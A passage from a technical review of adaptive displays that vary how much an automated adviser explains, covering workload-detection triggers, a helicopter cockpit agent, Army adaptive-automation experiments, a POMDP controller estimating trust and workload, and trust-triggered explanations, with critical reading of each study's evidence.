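People found the task hardest without any AI, which suggests that the explanations did not overload them. The harm came from wrong advice, and making people pause or ask for the advice reduced it. The three forcing designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment gives some support to a button that reveals the advice. The button on the vehicle task reveals only the reasons, because the advice is always visible.

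*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, a June 2026 follow-up by Margondai, Rader and colleagues, describes the 2021 experiment correctly. It moves away from the January article's picture of autonomy as a battery that explanations drain, and acknowledges that researchers have not reliably replicated the depletion effects behind earlier theories of this kind. It proposes that people recover their capacity within a session when information arrives more slowly and they start making their own judgements again. The January article said that tests of its predictions on people were under way, but the June article is also purely theoretical.

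## Detecting overload and changing the display in response

An adaptive display can relieve an overloaded operator only if the software detects the overload in time. Most research on this problem concerns adaptive automation, which takes over part of the operator's job. The findings about detection also apply to displays, but the findings about benefits may not, because hiding a graph leaves the operator with the same tasks.

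### From signal to screen

The software measures a signal, estimates the operator's state from it, and applies a rule that changes the display and later restores it. On the rain mission, it might hide the bar graphs when the operator responds slowly to an extra task.

Any of these steps can fail. The operator may respond late only because their hand was on the mouse. Or the software may correctly detect that the operator is busy, but they are busy comparing the graphs with the map, and the rule removes the graphs before they finish.

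Timing is a further problem, because software usually averages a noisy signal over a period, which delays its response. Suppose workload jumps from 40 to 90 on a 100-point scale when a mission begins, and the display changes when the average reaches 70. An average over the last 50 seconds takes 30 seconds to reach 70, which is the whole time allowed for the decision. A 10-second average takes 6 seconds but is noisier.

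### What each trigger detects

| Trigger | What it detects | How late it arrives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task event, such as a new threat | A change in the situation | Almost at once | The operator may be coping well |
| Model of task demands | How much work the current tasks should involve | At once, or early if the plan is known | People differ, and the model may omit some of the work |
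| Performance | Errors and missed actions | After the harm has begun | People can hide overload by trying harder |
| Response time on an extra task | Little spare capacity | After several responses | The operator may simply ignore the extra task |
| Eye movements and pupil size | Where the operator looks, and signs of effort | Seconds | Looking is not understanding, and light changes the pupil |
| Heart signals | Effort, stress or exertion | Often tens of seconds | Movement and alarm produce similar changes |
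| Brain signals | Electrical activity linked to effort | Seconds | Muscle activity adds noise, and patterns differ between people |

Response time can also contribute to a running estimate of workload and trust, together with whether the operator agrees with the advice.

Changes in a display's brightness can alter pupil size, which complicates its use as a measure of workload. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, measured aviators' pupils with and without an extra panel on the screen. Because the two screens differed in brightness, they recorded a resting baseline for each. Without such a correction, an adaptive display could respond to its own changes. If hiding a bright panel darkened the screen, the operator's pupils would widen, and the software could interpret that as higher workload.

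### Estimating a helicopter pilot's workload

Roques, Keriven Serpollet and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Assessment of Mental Workload During Complex Human–Machine Interaction*, tried to estimate workload throughout realistic flights. In 2017 and 2018, they collected data from nine professional helicopter pilots in a full-motion simulator, then dropped two because of faulty sensors. Each pilot flew a routine reconnaissance mission and then a harder medical rescue with bad weather and an engine failure. At key moments, the pilots rated their workload aloud from 0 to 100.

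The model used 76 measures of the pilot's body, the helicopter's state and the pilot's use of the controls to classify each moment as high or low workload. Roques and colleagues defined high workload as anything above the 75th percentile of that pilot's ratings on the routine mission.

The model's reported area under the curve (AUC) is 0.836. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen high-workload moment than to a randomly chosen low-workload one, so guessing would score 0.5. Measures of the helicopter and the controls, each used alone, scored about 0.1 higher than the bodily signals. The most useful measures recorded how much the pilot was moving the controls.

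The model would probably be less accurate with a new pilot, because it was trained on earlier ratings from the same pilots whose later ratings it had to predict. Roques and colleagues report that differences between individuals kept it from generalising well to all of them at once. They also subtracted each pilot's average on the routine mission from the bodily signals, so a new pilot would need to fly for about an hour before the software had a comparable baseline. They cite a flight-simulator study using brain signals, which concluded that such models need to be fitted to each individual.

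The model was also less accurate during tasks that had little effect on the flight data. That matters for supervisors of uninhabited vehicles, who may sit almost still while they think through a hard decision.

Even a model with an AUC of 0.84 could trigger many unnecessary display changes. A model of roughly this quality might flag 75% of overloaded moments and 25% of the others. If an operator is overloaded in 10 moments out of 100, the model would flag 7 or 8 of them, along with 22 or 23 of the remaining 90. Three out of four changes would then occur when the operator was not overloaded.

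### Events, errors and the operator's own choice

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies of automation that changes how much of the work it does. Compared with fixed automation or manual control, this kind of automation reduced workload by about half a standard deviation and improved performance by about a third of one. The benefits were largest when the operator's state triggered the change, smaller when events did, and smallest and least consistent when performance did. The ranking compares experiments that used different tasks, so differences between the tasks may explain part of it.

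Sauer and colleagues compared triggers more directly in experiments published in 2012 and 2013. By Johnson's account, people under high stress worked more actively and felt more confident when they could change the level of automation themselves than when the software changed it. Performance triggers sometimes left people more tired and anxious than event triggers or operator control did, and with a higher perceived workload. In a low-stress setting in the 2012 experiment, no method showed a clear advantage on the main task.

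Losing a bar graph after a mistake may be less upsetting than losing control of a task, so the emotional effects may not carry over to displays. The timing problem does carry over, because a performance trigger on the vehicle task fires only after the operator has sent the wrong vehicle.

Johnson describes hybrid triggers that activate only when two signals agree, such as falling performance and high workload. Suppose 10 of every 100 moments are overloaded, and two signals each catch 75% of those and wrongly flag 25% of the others, with independent errors. Both signals would flag about 6 of the 10 overloaded moments and about 6 of the other 90. Half of the display changes would be justified, but the software would miss more than four in ten overloaded moments. Real signals often err for the same reasons, so the improvement over a single signal would probably be smaller.

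### A cockpit agent that follows the crew's tasks

Researchers at Bundeswehr University Munich built a software agent for military helicopters whose commander also directs several uninhabited aircraft. *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes how the agent decides when to help. The agent estimates workload from what the crew is doing, without needing heart or brain signals.

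The agent uses a list of the tasks a crew can perform, organised from whole mission phases down to single actions. It breaks the mission plan into these actions and infers which ones the crew is working on from where they look, which controls they use and what they say. Each action has a score for each of eight mental resources, such as visual-spatial attention, listening to speech, or using the hands. When several actions overlap, the agent combines their scores and adds extra workload where they compete for the same resource. Reading a map while watching the terrain therefore counts as harder than reading it while listening to the radio.

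Because the agent has the plan, it can run the same calculation for the next few minutes and predict a workload peak. It considers stepping in when it predicts or detects a peak, when the crew has neglected a planned task, or when a critical event occurs, such as a system failure or a threat to one of the aircraft.

If the crew is not already dealing with the problem, the agent calculates whether they could take it on as well as their current work. Its response depends on the answer:

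- If they have the capacity, it opens a dialog box and highlights the relevant items on the display.
- If they don't, it simplifies the problem, for instance with a button that carries out a proposed solution or by raising the level of automation.
- If they can't cope and the risk is high, it does the task itself, announces this aloud and adds the task to a list on the screen.

In one simulated mission, a heavily loaded helicopter took off with enemy troops approaching. The pilot was busy taking off and finding the helicopter's position on the map, which both demand visual-spatial attention. He had not completed the after-takeoff checklist, which includes switching on the helicopter's electronic defences. The agent completed it for him. He rated the timing 6 out of 7 and the clarity of the agent's approach 5 out of 7.

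Brand and Schulte examined 45 interventions with the crews. Pilots felt supported in 84% of them and found 87% useful. They clearly understood which type of help the agent was giving in 78%, and felt they had enough time to solve the problem themselves in 67%. Brand and Schulte report that the agent saved the helicopter several times, for example by extending the landing gear just before touchdown. But they tested only a few pilots and had no condition without the agent, so they cannot tell how often a crew would have caught the problem alone.

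An agent whose help keeps changing is harder to follow, so it has more to explain. In *Transparency for a Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent in a Manned–Unmanned Teaming Application*, Roth, Schulte and colleagues (2020) used the SAT levels to design explanations for a prototype of such an agent. The explanations covered its help with managing the helicopter's systems and planning the mission, and aimed to let the crew see what support the agent was giving, understand it, and anticipate what would follow. In an experiment with users, situation awareness and performance improved, and trust ratings suggested that people saw the agent as more human-like.

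In an earlier experiment, reported in *Design And Experimental Validation Of Transparent Behavior For A Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent*, Brand, Ebersoldt and colleagues (2018) also found that situation awareness was better and the agent seemed more intelligent. Seeming intelligent could be a disadvantage if it makes a crew less willing to question the agent. In both projects, the agent adapts its help to workload, so the results support explaining adaptive help but don't show that the amount of explanation should vary.

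### Should adaptive automation explain itself?

The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory experiment by Vogl and colleagues also tested whether adaptive automation should come with explanations, not whether the level of detail should vary. Each display stayed the same throughout a ten-minute block.

The 24 participants were qualified Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. They did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: putting out warning lights, tuning radios according to spoken instructions, keeping a moving circle on a target, and managing fuel. The software could take over any of the tasks but performed them only about as well as a novice.

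A model of task demands triggered the display changes. Vogl and colleagues had calculated a workload score for each of 192 combinations of task states, so the software could look up the current score and project it five seconds ahead. They chose this method because turning noisy bodily signals into reliable actions is not yet practical.

The transparent display showed aviators their estimated workload and the levels at which the software would act. The opaque display showed only the switches for each task. Under voluntary handoff, a switch changed colour to suggest a change, and the aviator decided whether to make it. Under forced handoff, the software made the change and the aviator could not reverse it. Every aviator worked with all four combinations of display and handoff, in varying order.

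The table gives average results. For performance and situation awareness, higher is better.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
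| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display increased workload and made multitasking and monitoring worse. They recommend using opaque displays with voluntary handoff by default and providing more transparency on request or in quieter phases.

Their averages don't support the case against transparency. The two displays differed reliably on a combined score built from ten workload measures ($p$ = 0.002), but a combined score doesn't show which display was better. Of the ten measures, only multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score differed reliably on their own, and both were better on average with the transparent display. Aviators' own workload ratings hardly differed ($p$ = 0.77). Vogl and colleagues also write that the opaque display improved projection, but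 their averages show the opposite. The text and the table cannot both be right, so the experiment is poor grounds for hiding explanations. Comprehension, however, was better with the opaque display in both the text and the table.

The evidence for voluntary handoff is firmer. Aviators understood the situation better when they made the changes themselves ($p$ < 0.001), and they did better on the radio task. They also spent less time watching the fuel task while the software ran it, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as trust. Part of the gain in understanding may come from the questions, because one asked which tasks had been automated, and someone who had just switched them over would find that easy to answer.

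The transparent panel also let aviators adjust how the software made its decisions, so its effects may come from that control as well as from the information it showed. The recommendation to show detail on request remains untested, because no one in the experiment could request it.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* gives another reason to be cautious about hiding explanations. Across its 17 experiments, transparency tended to improve awareness and performance without adding workload when people supervised a system or responded to its proposals. The aviators' ratings give little sign that an extra panel burdened them more, though it plausibly could have, since they had more to do by hand than most supervisors.

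In the Army report, a statistical model used the workload measures to identify which display aviators had used. It was right 96.9% of the time for aviators left out of its training data, but it did not identify whether they were overloaded.

### Less detail or different detail

High workload has different causes, which a single score doesn't distinguish. One operator may be busy because several conditions affect the vehicles, and seeing the reasoning behind the advice could save effort. Another may be busy with radio calls and have time only for a short summary. A rule that hides the reasoning when the workload score exceeds 70 would hide it from both operators.

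The rule can remove detail when that detail is most useful. If extra conditions on the map push the workload estimate over the threshold, the operator loses the graphs on the missions where an omission is most likely.

The cockpit agent's eight scores are a better starting point because they show which resource is overloaded. The designer can then change the form of the information and keep its content. A pilot whose eyes are busy might still take in a short spoken message, while a commander listening to the radio might need the same message as an icon.

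On the rain mission, a designer could also drop the bars from the reduced display and keep a short list of the conditions in the Recommender's calculation. The operator could compare that list with the symbols on the map and notice that rain was missing. The list would take less reading than the full graphs and would preserve the evidence of the mistake. It would take an experiment to find out whether busy operators would make the comparison.

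### Keeping the display from flickering

If the workload estimate hovers around a threshold, the display changes repeatedly. Suppose the software hides the graphs whenever estimated workload is above 70, and six successive estimates are 68, 72, 69, 73, 67 and 71. The graphs disappear three times and return twice, although the operator's workload has barely changed.

Engineers call the two-threshold remedy hysteresis. With $w_t$ for the estimate at time $t$, $H$ for the upper level and $L$ for the lower one, the rule is

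$$
\text{detail at time } t =
\begin{cases}
\text{hidden} & \text{if } w_t > H \\
\text{shown} & \text{if } w_t < L \\
\text{unchanged} & \text{if } L \le w_t \le H
\end{cases}
$$

If $H$ is 70 and $L$ is 50, the graphs disappear at 72 and stay hidden for the remaining four estimates. The Army simulator also used two thresholds, but for handing over tasks. Above a red line, the software took over a task or suggested doing so, and below a green line it gave one back or suggested giving one back.

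The gap between the levels has to be wider than the noise in the estimate, and it has to allow for the display's own effect on workload. Suppose reading the graphs adds 25 points to workload. An operator at 72 loses the graphs and drops to 47. Since that is below 50, the graphs come back, workload returns to 72, and the cycle repeats. Lowering $L$ to 40 would stop the cycle, but the graphs would then stay hidden until the mission became considerably easier.

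The opposite problem arises when detail saves work, as it did in the 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues. If hiding the detail adds 5 points to an operator's workload score, a score of 72 rises to 77 and must then fall further before the detail returns. The software would keep the detail hidden partly because hiding it had made the work harder. Separate levels for hiding and restoring detail cannot fix this, because the rule hides detail when it should show it.

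Designers can also set a minimum time between changes, or allow changes only between decisions. The vehicle task has a break after each mission, so the graphs need not disappear while someone is reading them. A helicopter crew has fewer such breaks. Johnson found that people's trust developed better when they could quickly override an adaptive system, and a display could allow this with a button that keeps the detail open. An operator could then finish comparing the graphs with the map, even if the software estimated that they were overloaded.

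## A controller that sets transparency from estimated trust and workload

Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built a controller that considers the consequences of mistakes when choosing how much detail to show an operator. A simple workload threshold would hide detail from a busy operator whether a mistake wasted four seconds or twenty. After every decision, the controller updates an estimate of the operator's trust and workload, then picks one of three levels of detail for the next decision. In tests with people, it led to better decisions than a fixed display with little detail and faster ones than a fixed display with a lot, but it did not beat the fixed displays on both measures.

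### Searching buildings with a fallible robot

Participants worked online. In each mission they searched 15 buildings for gunmen and tried to finish as quickly as possible. Each building had an even chance of containing gunmen, and participants had to choose their armour before going in. The time a building took depended on that choice:

| | No gunmen | Gunmen |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 3 s | 23 s, including 20 s to recover from an injury |
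| Heavy armour | 7 s | 7 s |

A robot surveyed each building first and recommended light or heavy armour. It was right 70% of the time, and its errors were equally likely to be false alarms and misses. Participants did not know how often it failed. Its report came in three versions:

- Low transparency gave the robot's finding, "gunmen present" or "gunmen absent", and the recommended armour.
- Medium transparency added a bar with the danger level from the robot's sensor.
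- High transparency added seven thermal images from inside the building.

The bar's reading was above the robot's threshold whenever the robot reported gunmen and below it otherwise, so the bar could never contradict the recommendation. At most, a reading close to the threshold might raise doubt. Unlike the bar graphs in the vehicle task, the images were independent evidence, because participants could search them for gunmen themselves.

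### What perfect information would save

With these payoffs, it is possible to work out by hand the most that extra detail could save. When the robot recommends light armour, there is a 30% chance that it has missed gunmen. Following the advice takes an average of

$$0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 23 = 9.0 \text{ seconds}$$

Heavy armour always takes 7 seconds, so a participant with no other information should reject the recommendation. Someone who knew for certain whether gunmen were inside would wear light armour in the safe buildings and heavy armour in the others:

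$$0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 7 = 4.2 \text{ seconds}$$

Perfect information therefore saves 2.8 seconds after a light-armour recommendation. After a heavy-armour recommendation, the chance of gunmen is 70%. Without more information, heavy armour is again the best choice, at 7 seconds. Perfect information cuts the average to 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 7 = 5.8 seconds, saving 1.2 seconds.

If the only goal is to finish quickly, even flawless images are worth showing only when they delay the decision by less than these savings. Real images are less useful because people can misread them.

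The payoffs also mean that choosing the right armour more often can take longer. A participant who follows every recommendation chooses correctly 70% of the time and spends an average of 120 seconds per mission inside the buildings, while one who always wears heavy armour is right only half the time but averages 105 seconds. With perfect information, the average would be 75 seconds. Light-armour advice is worth following blindly only if it is right more than 80% of the time, so rejecting it can be sensible even though most of it is correct.

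### Estimating trust and workload

The controller can't observe trust or workload directly, so Akash and colleagues treated the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP is a model for making a series of choices about something whose condition is hidden and has to be inferred from signs. "Markov" means that the next condition depends only on the present one and on what happens now.

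| Part of the model | In the building search |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | Trust is low or high, and workload is low or high, which makes four combinations |
| Actions | The robot's recommendation, whether its last recommendation was right, and the level of transparency |
| Observations | Whether the participant agrees with the robot, and how long they take to respond |
| Transition probabilities | How likely trust and workload are to change after each action |
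| Emission probabilities | How likely each observation is in each state |
| Reward | A penalty, in seconds, for poor armour choices and slow responses |

The model counts three things as actions: the transparency, the robot's current recommendation, and whether its last recommendation was right. The controller can set only the transparency, because the recommendation depends on what the robot finds in the building and the outcome of the last one is already settled.

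To estimate the probabilities, Akash and colleagues recruited 221 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person completed three missions in random order, one at each fixed level of transparency. The researchers excluded 25 people who took longer than about 40 seconds to respond at least once, reasoning that they probably weren't paying attention. They then searched for the probabilities that best fit the decisions of the remaining 196.

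In the fitted model, a participant has a 0.87 probability of starting with high trust. Participants with high trust agree with the robot 97.87% of the time, and those with low trust disagree 99.71% of the time. The model uses response times to estimate workload. The estimated average response time is 0.7 seconds under low workload and 3.0 seconds under high workload, and any response longer than about 1.2 seconds is more likely under high workload.

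The controller's estimate is a belief $b(s)$, the probability that the participant is in state $s$. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

$$b'(s') = \frac{p(o \mid s')\,\sum_{s} p(s' \mid s, a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''} p(o \mid s'')\,\sum_{s} p(s'' \mid s, a)\,b(s)}$$

The sum in the numerator is the predicted probability of state $s'$ before the participant responds. Multiplying by $p(o \mid s')$ gives more weight to states in which the observed response is common, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

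Suppose a participant disagrees with the robot on the first building. Leaving out the forecast, or transition, step to keep the arithmetic short, the new probability of high trust is

$$\frac{0.0213 \times 0.8714}{0.0213 \times 0.8714 + 0.9971 \times 0.1286} \approx 0.13$$

A single disagreement lowers the trust estimate from 0.87 to 0.13. Workload estimates can change almost as sharply. With the same simplification, a three-second response raises the probability of high workload from its initial 0.69 to about 0.99.

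The transition step matters more as the mission goes on. If the participant agrees on the first building, the probability of high trust rises to 0.9996. Without a transition step, trust is assumed to be fixed, so a disagreement on the second building would be treated as a fluke and lower the probability only to 0.98. With a transition step in which one in ten trusting participants loses trust between buildings (a figure invented for illustration), the forecast for the second building is about 0.90, and the disagreement lowers it to about 0.16.

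### How close "trust" is to agreement

In this model, agreement almost always indicates high trust and disagreement almost always indicates low trust, so the trust state is little more than a label for what the participant just did. The controller cannot distinguish someone who distrusts robots from someone who studies the thermal images, sees a gunman and rejects a wrong recommendation, or from someone who rejects light-armour advice because heavy armour is quicker on average.

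Similarly, "high workload" mostly means a slow response, so a participant who studies all seven images will usually count as having high workload.

If the only aim is to predict the next response, a controller can use any state that predicts agreement well, whatever its label. The labels matter more when someone interprets the results, because a change in this kind of trust doesn't show that a participant's opinion of the robot has changed. Akash and colleagues conclude from the fitted probabilities that transparency does not affect trust directly, and that its effect depends on current trust, the risk and the robot's reliability. A more cautious reading is that these factors change how often people agree.

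### Choosing the next display

The reward combines the quality of the armour choice with the speed of the response:

$$R = \zeta R_T + (1-\zeta) R_W$$

$R_T$ is the expected search time, including any recovery from injury, and $R_W$ is the expected response time. Both times count as negative, so the controller tries to keep them short. The weight $\zeta$ sets their relative importance. At $\zeta$ = 0.50, a second lost to a poor armour choice counts the same as a second spent deciding. It counts about ten times as much at 0.91 and nineteen times at 0.95. Participants were trying to finish as quickly as possible, so a weight of 0.50 is closest to their goal.

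Finding the exact best policy for a POMDP can take too much computation, so Akash and colleagues used an approximation called Q-MDP. They first calculated $Q(s,a)$, the total expected reward from choosing action $a$ if the software knew that the participant was in state $s$. Later buildings counted for slightly less than the current one. The controller then weights these values by its belief and picks the transparency level $\tau$ with the highest average:

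$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau} \sum_{s} b(s)\,Q(s, [\text{recommendation}, \text{experience}, \tau])$$

In an example with invented values, high transparency has a value of −120 if trust is high and −105 if trust is low, while low transparency has a value of −130 if trust is high and −100 if trust is low. When the probability of high trust is 0.87, high transparency averages −118 and low transparency averages −126, so the controller shows the images. After one disagreement, the probability falls to 0.13. High transparency then averages −107 and low transparency −104, so the controller hides the images.

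Q-MDP is simple because it assumes that all uncertainty about the participant ends after the next step. As a result, the value it calculates for a display doesn't include any benefit from helping the software learn more about the participant.

A bigger simplification is that the modelled participant's chance of agreeing depends only on trust, so a trusting participant is equally likely to accept right and wrong advice. Transparency in the model can change how likely people are to agree, but it can't help them tell good recommendations from bad ones, which is the main reason to show thermal images. At best, the modelled participant rejects nearly all light-armour advice, accepts nearly all heavy-armour advice, and averages about 7 seconds per building. With perfect information, the average would be 5. A controller that accounted for this benefit of the images might have shown them more often.

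### Three policies and how they performed

| Weight $\zeta$ | How the policy sets transparency |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | Medium in most situations, sometimes low, never high |
| 0.91 | High when high trust is very probable |
| 0.95 | High over a wider range of situations |

With $\zeta$ at 0.50, the policy depends on the recommendation. After light-armour advice, it uses medium transparency when trust and workload are both probably high, because someone who accepts the advice without thinking risks a 20-second recovery. If the robot was right last time, it does so even at a lower probability of high trust. After heavy-armour advice, wrongly accepting wastes only four seconds, so the policy is meant to encourage agreement. It uses low transparency if the robot was right last time, trust is probably high and workload is probably low.

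The other two policies show the images to people who seem to trust the robot most. In the fitted model, high transparency was usually the most likely to turn high trust into low trust. Akash and colleagues explain that the images let people notice faulty recommendations, but the model represents this only as a loss of trust.

They tested the policies in two further online experiments. In one, 100 participants (after exclusions) each did one mission with fixed high transparency, one with the policy for 0.50 and one with the policy for 0.95. In the other, 97 participants used fixed medium transparency, fixed high transparency and the policy for 0.91. The data for fixed low transparency came from the experiment used to build the model.

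Among the fixed displays, high transparency led to the best armour choices, followed by medium and then low, but people responded faster with the low and medium displays. The adaptive policies fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both decision quality and speed, and a larger $\zeta$ brought them closer to fixed high transparency. The policy with $\zeta = 0.91$ led to better decisions than fixed medium transparency but slower responses.

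The policies therefore let a designer choose how to balance good decisions against fast ones. Akash and colleagues suggest more than this in their abstract, where they write that changing transparency in this way can optimise the joint performance of the human and the machine. Their significance tests show that performance varied across the displays, but not that any adaptive policy beat the best fixed display for a given purpose. They also did not report total mission time, the sum of the two measures, which would have shown which display best served the participants' own goal.

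The experiments also don't show whether the estimates of trust and workload helped. Software that alternated between the low and high displays at random would probably also score between them on both measures. To show that the estimates matter, the controller would have to beat a random schedule with the same mix of displays. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) includes a similar control, but it tests the timing of help from a language model rather than the level of detail. Accuracy was 62% when the help arrived at moments of detected overload, and 51% and 55% in two comparison conditions with random or deliberately wrong timing.

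The decision scores combine two kinds of mistake. Wearing light armour among gunmen adds 16 seconds compared with wearing heavy armour, while wearing heavy armour in a safe building adds four seconds compared with wearing light armour. A better score could mean that participants caught more of the robot's errors, or just that they wore heavy armour more often. Without separate rates for accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, readers can't tell which happened.

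### Weak points in the model

Akash and colleagues modelled trust and workload as independent, though they acknowledge that a change in one could affect the other. For example, an overloaded person might accept advice to save effort, and a distrustful one might work harder to check it.

They also fitted the model to missions in which the display never changed, then used it to control displays that sometimes changed from one building to the next. The change itself may affect operators, who might take the sudden appearance of seven images as a warning or lose time finding the information again. On the vehicle task, Tatasciore and colleagues suspected that mixing displays within a block had kept students from developing a routine. Akash and colleagues suggest refitting the model to data from displays that change.

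Explaining each change might reduce the confusion, but it would give people more to read. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) looked at a related problem in shared control, where a robot infers a person's goal and helps them reach it. Showing people the robot's probabilities for all the possible goals did not consistently improve coordination or trust, and the paper recommends making the robot's inferred goal clear. It leaves displays that adapt to uncertainty, task complexity and the user's behaviour to future work.

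The controller used the same model for everyone, so it could mistake a naturally slow reader for someone who was always overloaded. The participants worked unsupervised for small payments, and the only penalty for a simulated injury was lost time. Soldiers or emergency crews would have more at stake and more practice. The controller also needs feedback on whether the robot's last recommendation was right. That is clear as soon as someone enters a building, but in other work it may not be clear until hours later, if ever.

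### An earlier test with a practice effect

An earlier version of the controller seemed to do better. In *Improving Human-Machine Collaboration Through Transparency-based Feedback*, Akash, Reid and Jain (2019) tested it with 81 online participants on a similar search of 14 buildings. Wearing protective gear made a search take 15 seconds instead of 5, but entering a dangerous building without it led to a two-minute recovery. The robot was right 80% of the time.

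One policy was designed only to keep trust high and workload low. The other also penalised wrong decisions, with a penalty ten times as large for an injury as for wearing gear unnecessarily. Both policies reduced response times, injuries and total mission time compared with a baseline mission. The policy that penalised errors reduced injuries more, but participants responded faster with the other policy. Akash and colleagues conclude that designers should aim for good task performance and not just trust.

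However, the baseline mission always came first, so participants had more practice by the time they used either policy. They may have learned to wear the gear even when the recommendation was to go in without it, because following that advice takes an average of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 125 = 29 seconds, while wearing the gear takes 15. Anyone injured in the first mission had good reason to wear the gear more often in the next two, whatever the display showed.

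The number of correct decisions did not change significantly ($p$ = 0.72). Injuries fell without a clear gain in correct decisions, as one would expect if people became more cautious but no better at recognising wrong advice. Practice can't explain the difference between the two policies, because their order was random, but it could explain much of their advantage over the baseline. The 2020 experiments are better evidence because their missions were in random order.

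### A version for driving

In *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation*, Akash, Jain and Misu (2020) dropped the assumption that trust and workload are independent. They modelled a car that steers, accelerates and brakes by itself while the driver supervises and can take over. The display either drew boxes around other road users, red for vehicles and blue for pedestrians, or showed no boxes.

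Sixteen people drove through simulated city intersections with different amounts of traffic, with and without pedestrians. The eye-tracking data from six were incomplete or too poor to use, so the model uses data from the other ten. It estimates trust from whether the driver lets the car continue or takes over, and workload from where the driver looks. In the model, trust and workload can each affect the other at a later time.

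In the fitted model, the boxes tended to keep trust higher but also raise workload. The researchers calculated a policy that would keep trust high when the car was reliable and low when it was not. The policy shows the boxes whenever the car's reliability is low. At intersections without pedestrians, it removes them for a busy driver if reliability is medium or high. When pedestrians are present, it can keep the boxes on even for a busy driver.

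Keeping the boxes on near pedestrians makes sense, since a missed pedestrian is far worse than a little extra workload. The reward doesn't account for this difference because it scores only the match between trust and reliability. Akash and colleagues suggest that drivers may see more risk when pedestrians are present and trust the car less without the boxes.

The measures of workload and reliability are doubtful. The model labels a driver's workload as high when their gaze is more widely spread, including over pedestrians and the pavement, but a driver carefully checking for people about to cross could also look around this way. "Reliability" means how far before the stop line the car halted, with more than 15 metres counting as high. This is closer to a measure of caution than of how often the car decides correctly. The policy also needs to know the car's current reliability, which is hardest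 to judge when the car has misread the scene.

The researchers calculated this policy but left testing it on drivers to future work. The driving study therefore adds a more realistic model but does not show that the resulting display helps drivers.

### Asking people how much they trust the system

In a later experiment, *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) asked participants to rate their trust in a simulated AI after each of 30 questions. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each question, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

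Doctors' trust in the AI predicted whether they would accept its diagnoses. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers used these ratings to trigger two kinds of text. A supporting explanation argued for the AI's answer, and a counter-explanation gave reasons it might be wrong. The table compares decisions made at the trust levels that triggered an explanation with those of people who never saw one. It covers only questions on which the person and the AI initially disagreed.

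| | Supporting explanation | Counter-explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating that triggers it | 0 to 4 | 9 or 10 |
| Error it should reduce | Rejecting right answers | Accepting wrong answers |
| Reduction in that error | 13–31% | 10–23% |
| Improvement in accuracy | 10–19% | 8–20% |

Other participants saw an explanation on every question. Constant supporting explanations brought smaller benefits and made the doctors less accurate overall, and constant counter-explanations were also less useful than those triggered by high trust. In a further experiment, participants were most accurate and had the least misplaced reliance when the display switched between the two kinds of explanation according to trust, on both the science questions and the diagnoses.

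This is better evidence for adaptive displays than the building search, because the adaptive version did better than both fixed ones. But the significance tests compare adaptive explanations with none, not with constant ones, and each group had only 20 or 30 people. The explanations could also change people's trust, so the low-trust decisions in one group may come from different kinds of people than the low-trust decisions in another.

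Some of the benefit may come from slowing people down. When participants received supporting explanations, they had to wait 15 seconds after seeing the advice before making a final choice. In another experiment, a 10-second pause with no new information reduced acceptance of wrong answers when trust was high.

The building-search controller changes how much evidence it shows, while Srinivasan and Thomason's controller switches between arguments for and against the advice. Counter-explanations could help an operator who has stopped checking, but on the rain mission, a counter-explanation based on the Recommender's own calculation would still not mention the rain.

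Few operators could stop to rate their trust after every decision, so Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate the ratings from people's behaviour during the task, using both simple rules and trained models. None predicted moments of low or high trust accurately enough. A controller that relies on agreement and response times can run without interrupting the operator, but those signals may be poor measures of trust.

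## Matching detail to planning, execution and review

A display can also change with the stage of the mission, which software can often read from the plan without estimating anyone's trust or workload. Operators may have hours before launch to study how a system reasons, and they have time after landing to review what it did, but during the mission they may have only seconds. Christopher Miller, a human factors researcher, therefore proposed "displaced transparency", which moves explanation to the quieter times before and after the mission. In *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, Holder, Huang and colleagues advise designers to consider it alongside the live interface.

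### The case for explaining early or late

Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships*, build on Miller's work. They point out that a fast system may have to act before its operator can take in the reasons, and that reading during a busy task takes attention away from the task. An operator with no attention to spare also learns little about how the system works, and so will probably need the same explanation next time. Someone who already understands the system might need only an occasional clarification during the mission, which would let designers clear the screen.

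The graphs on the vehicle task helped people who had only 12 seconds, so a short deadline doesn't necessarily leave no time to read. The argument for leaving explanations out of the execution phase is stronger when they are slow to take in or stay the same from one mission to the next.

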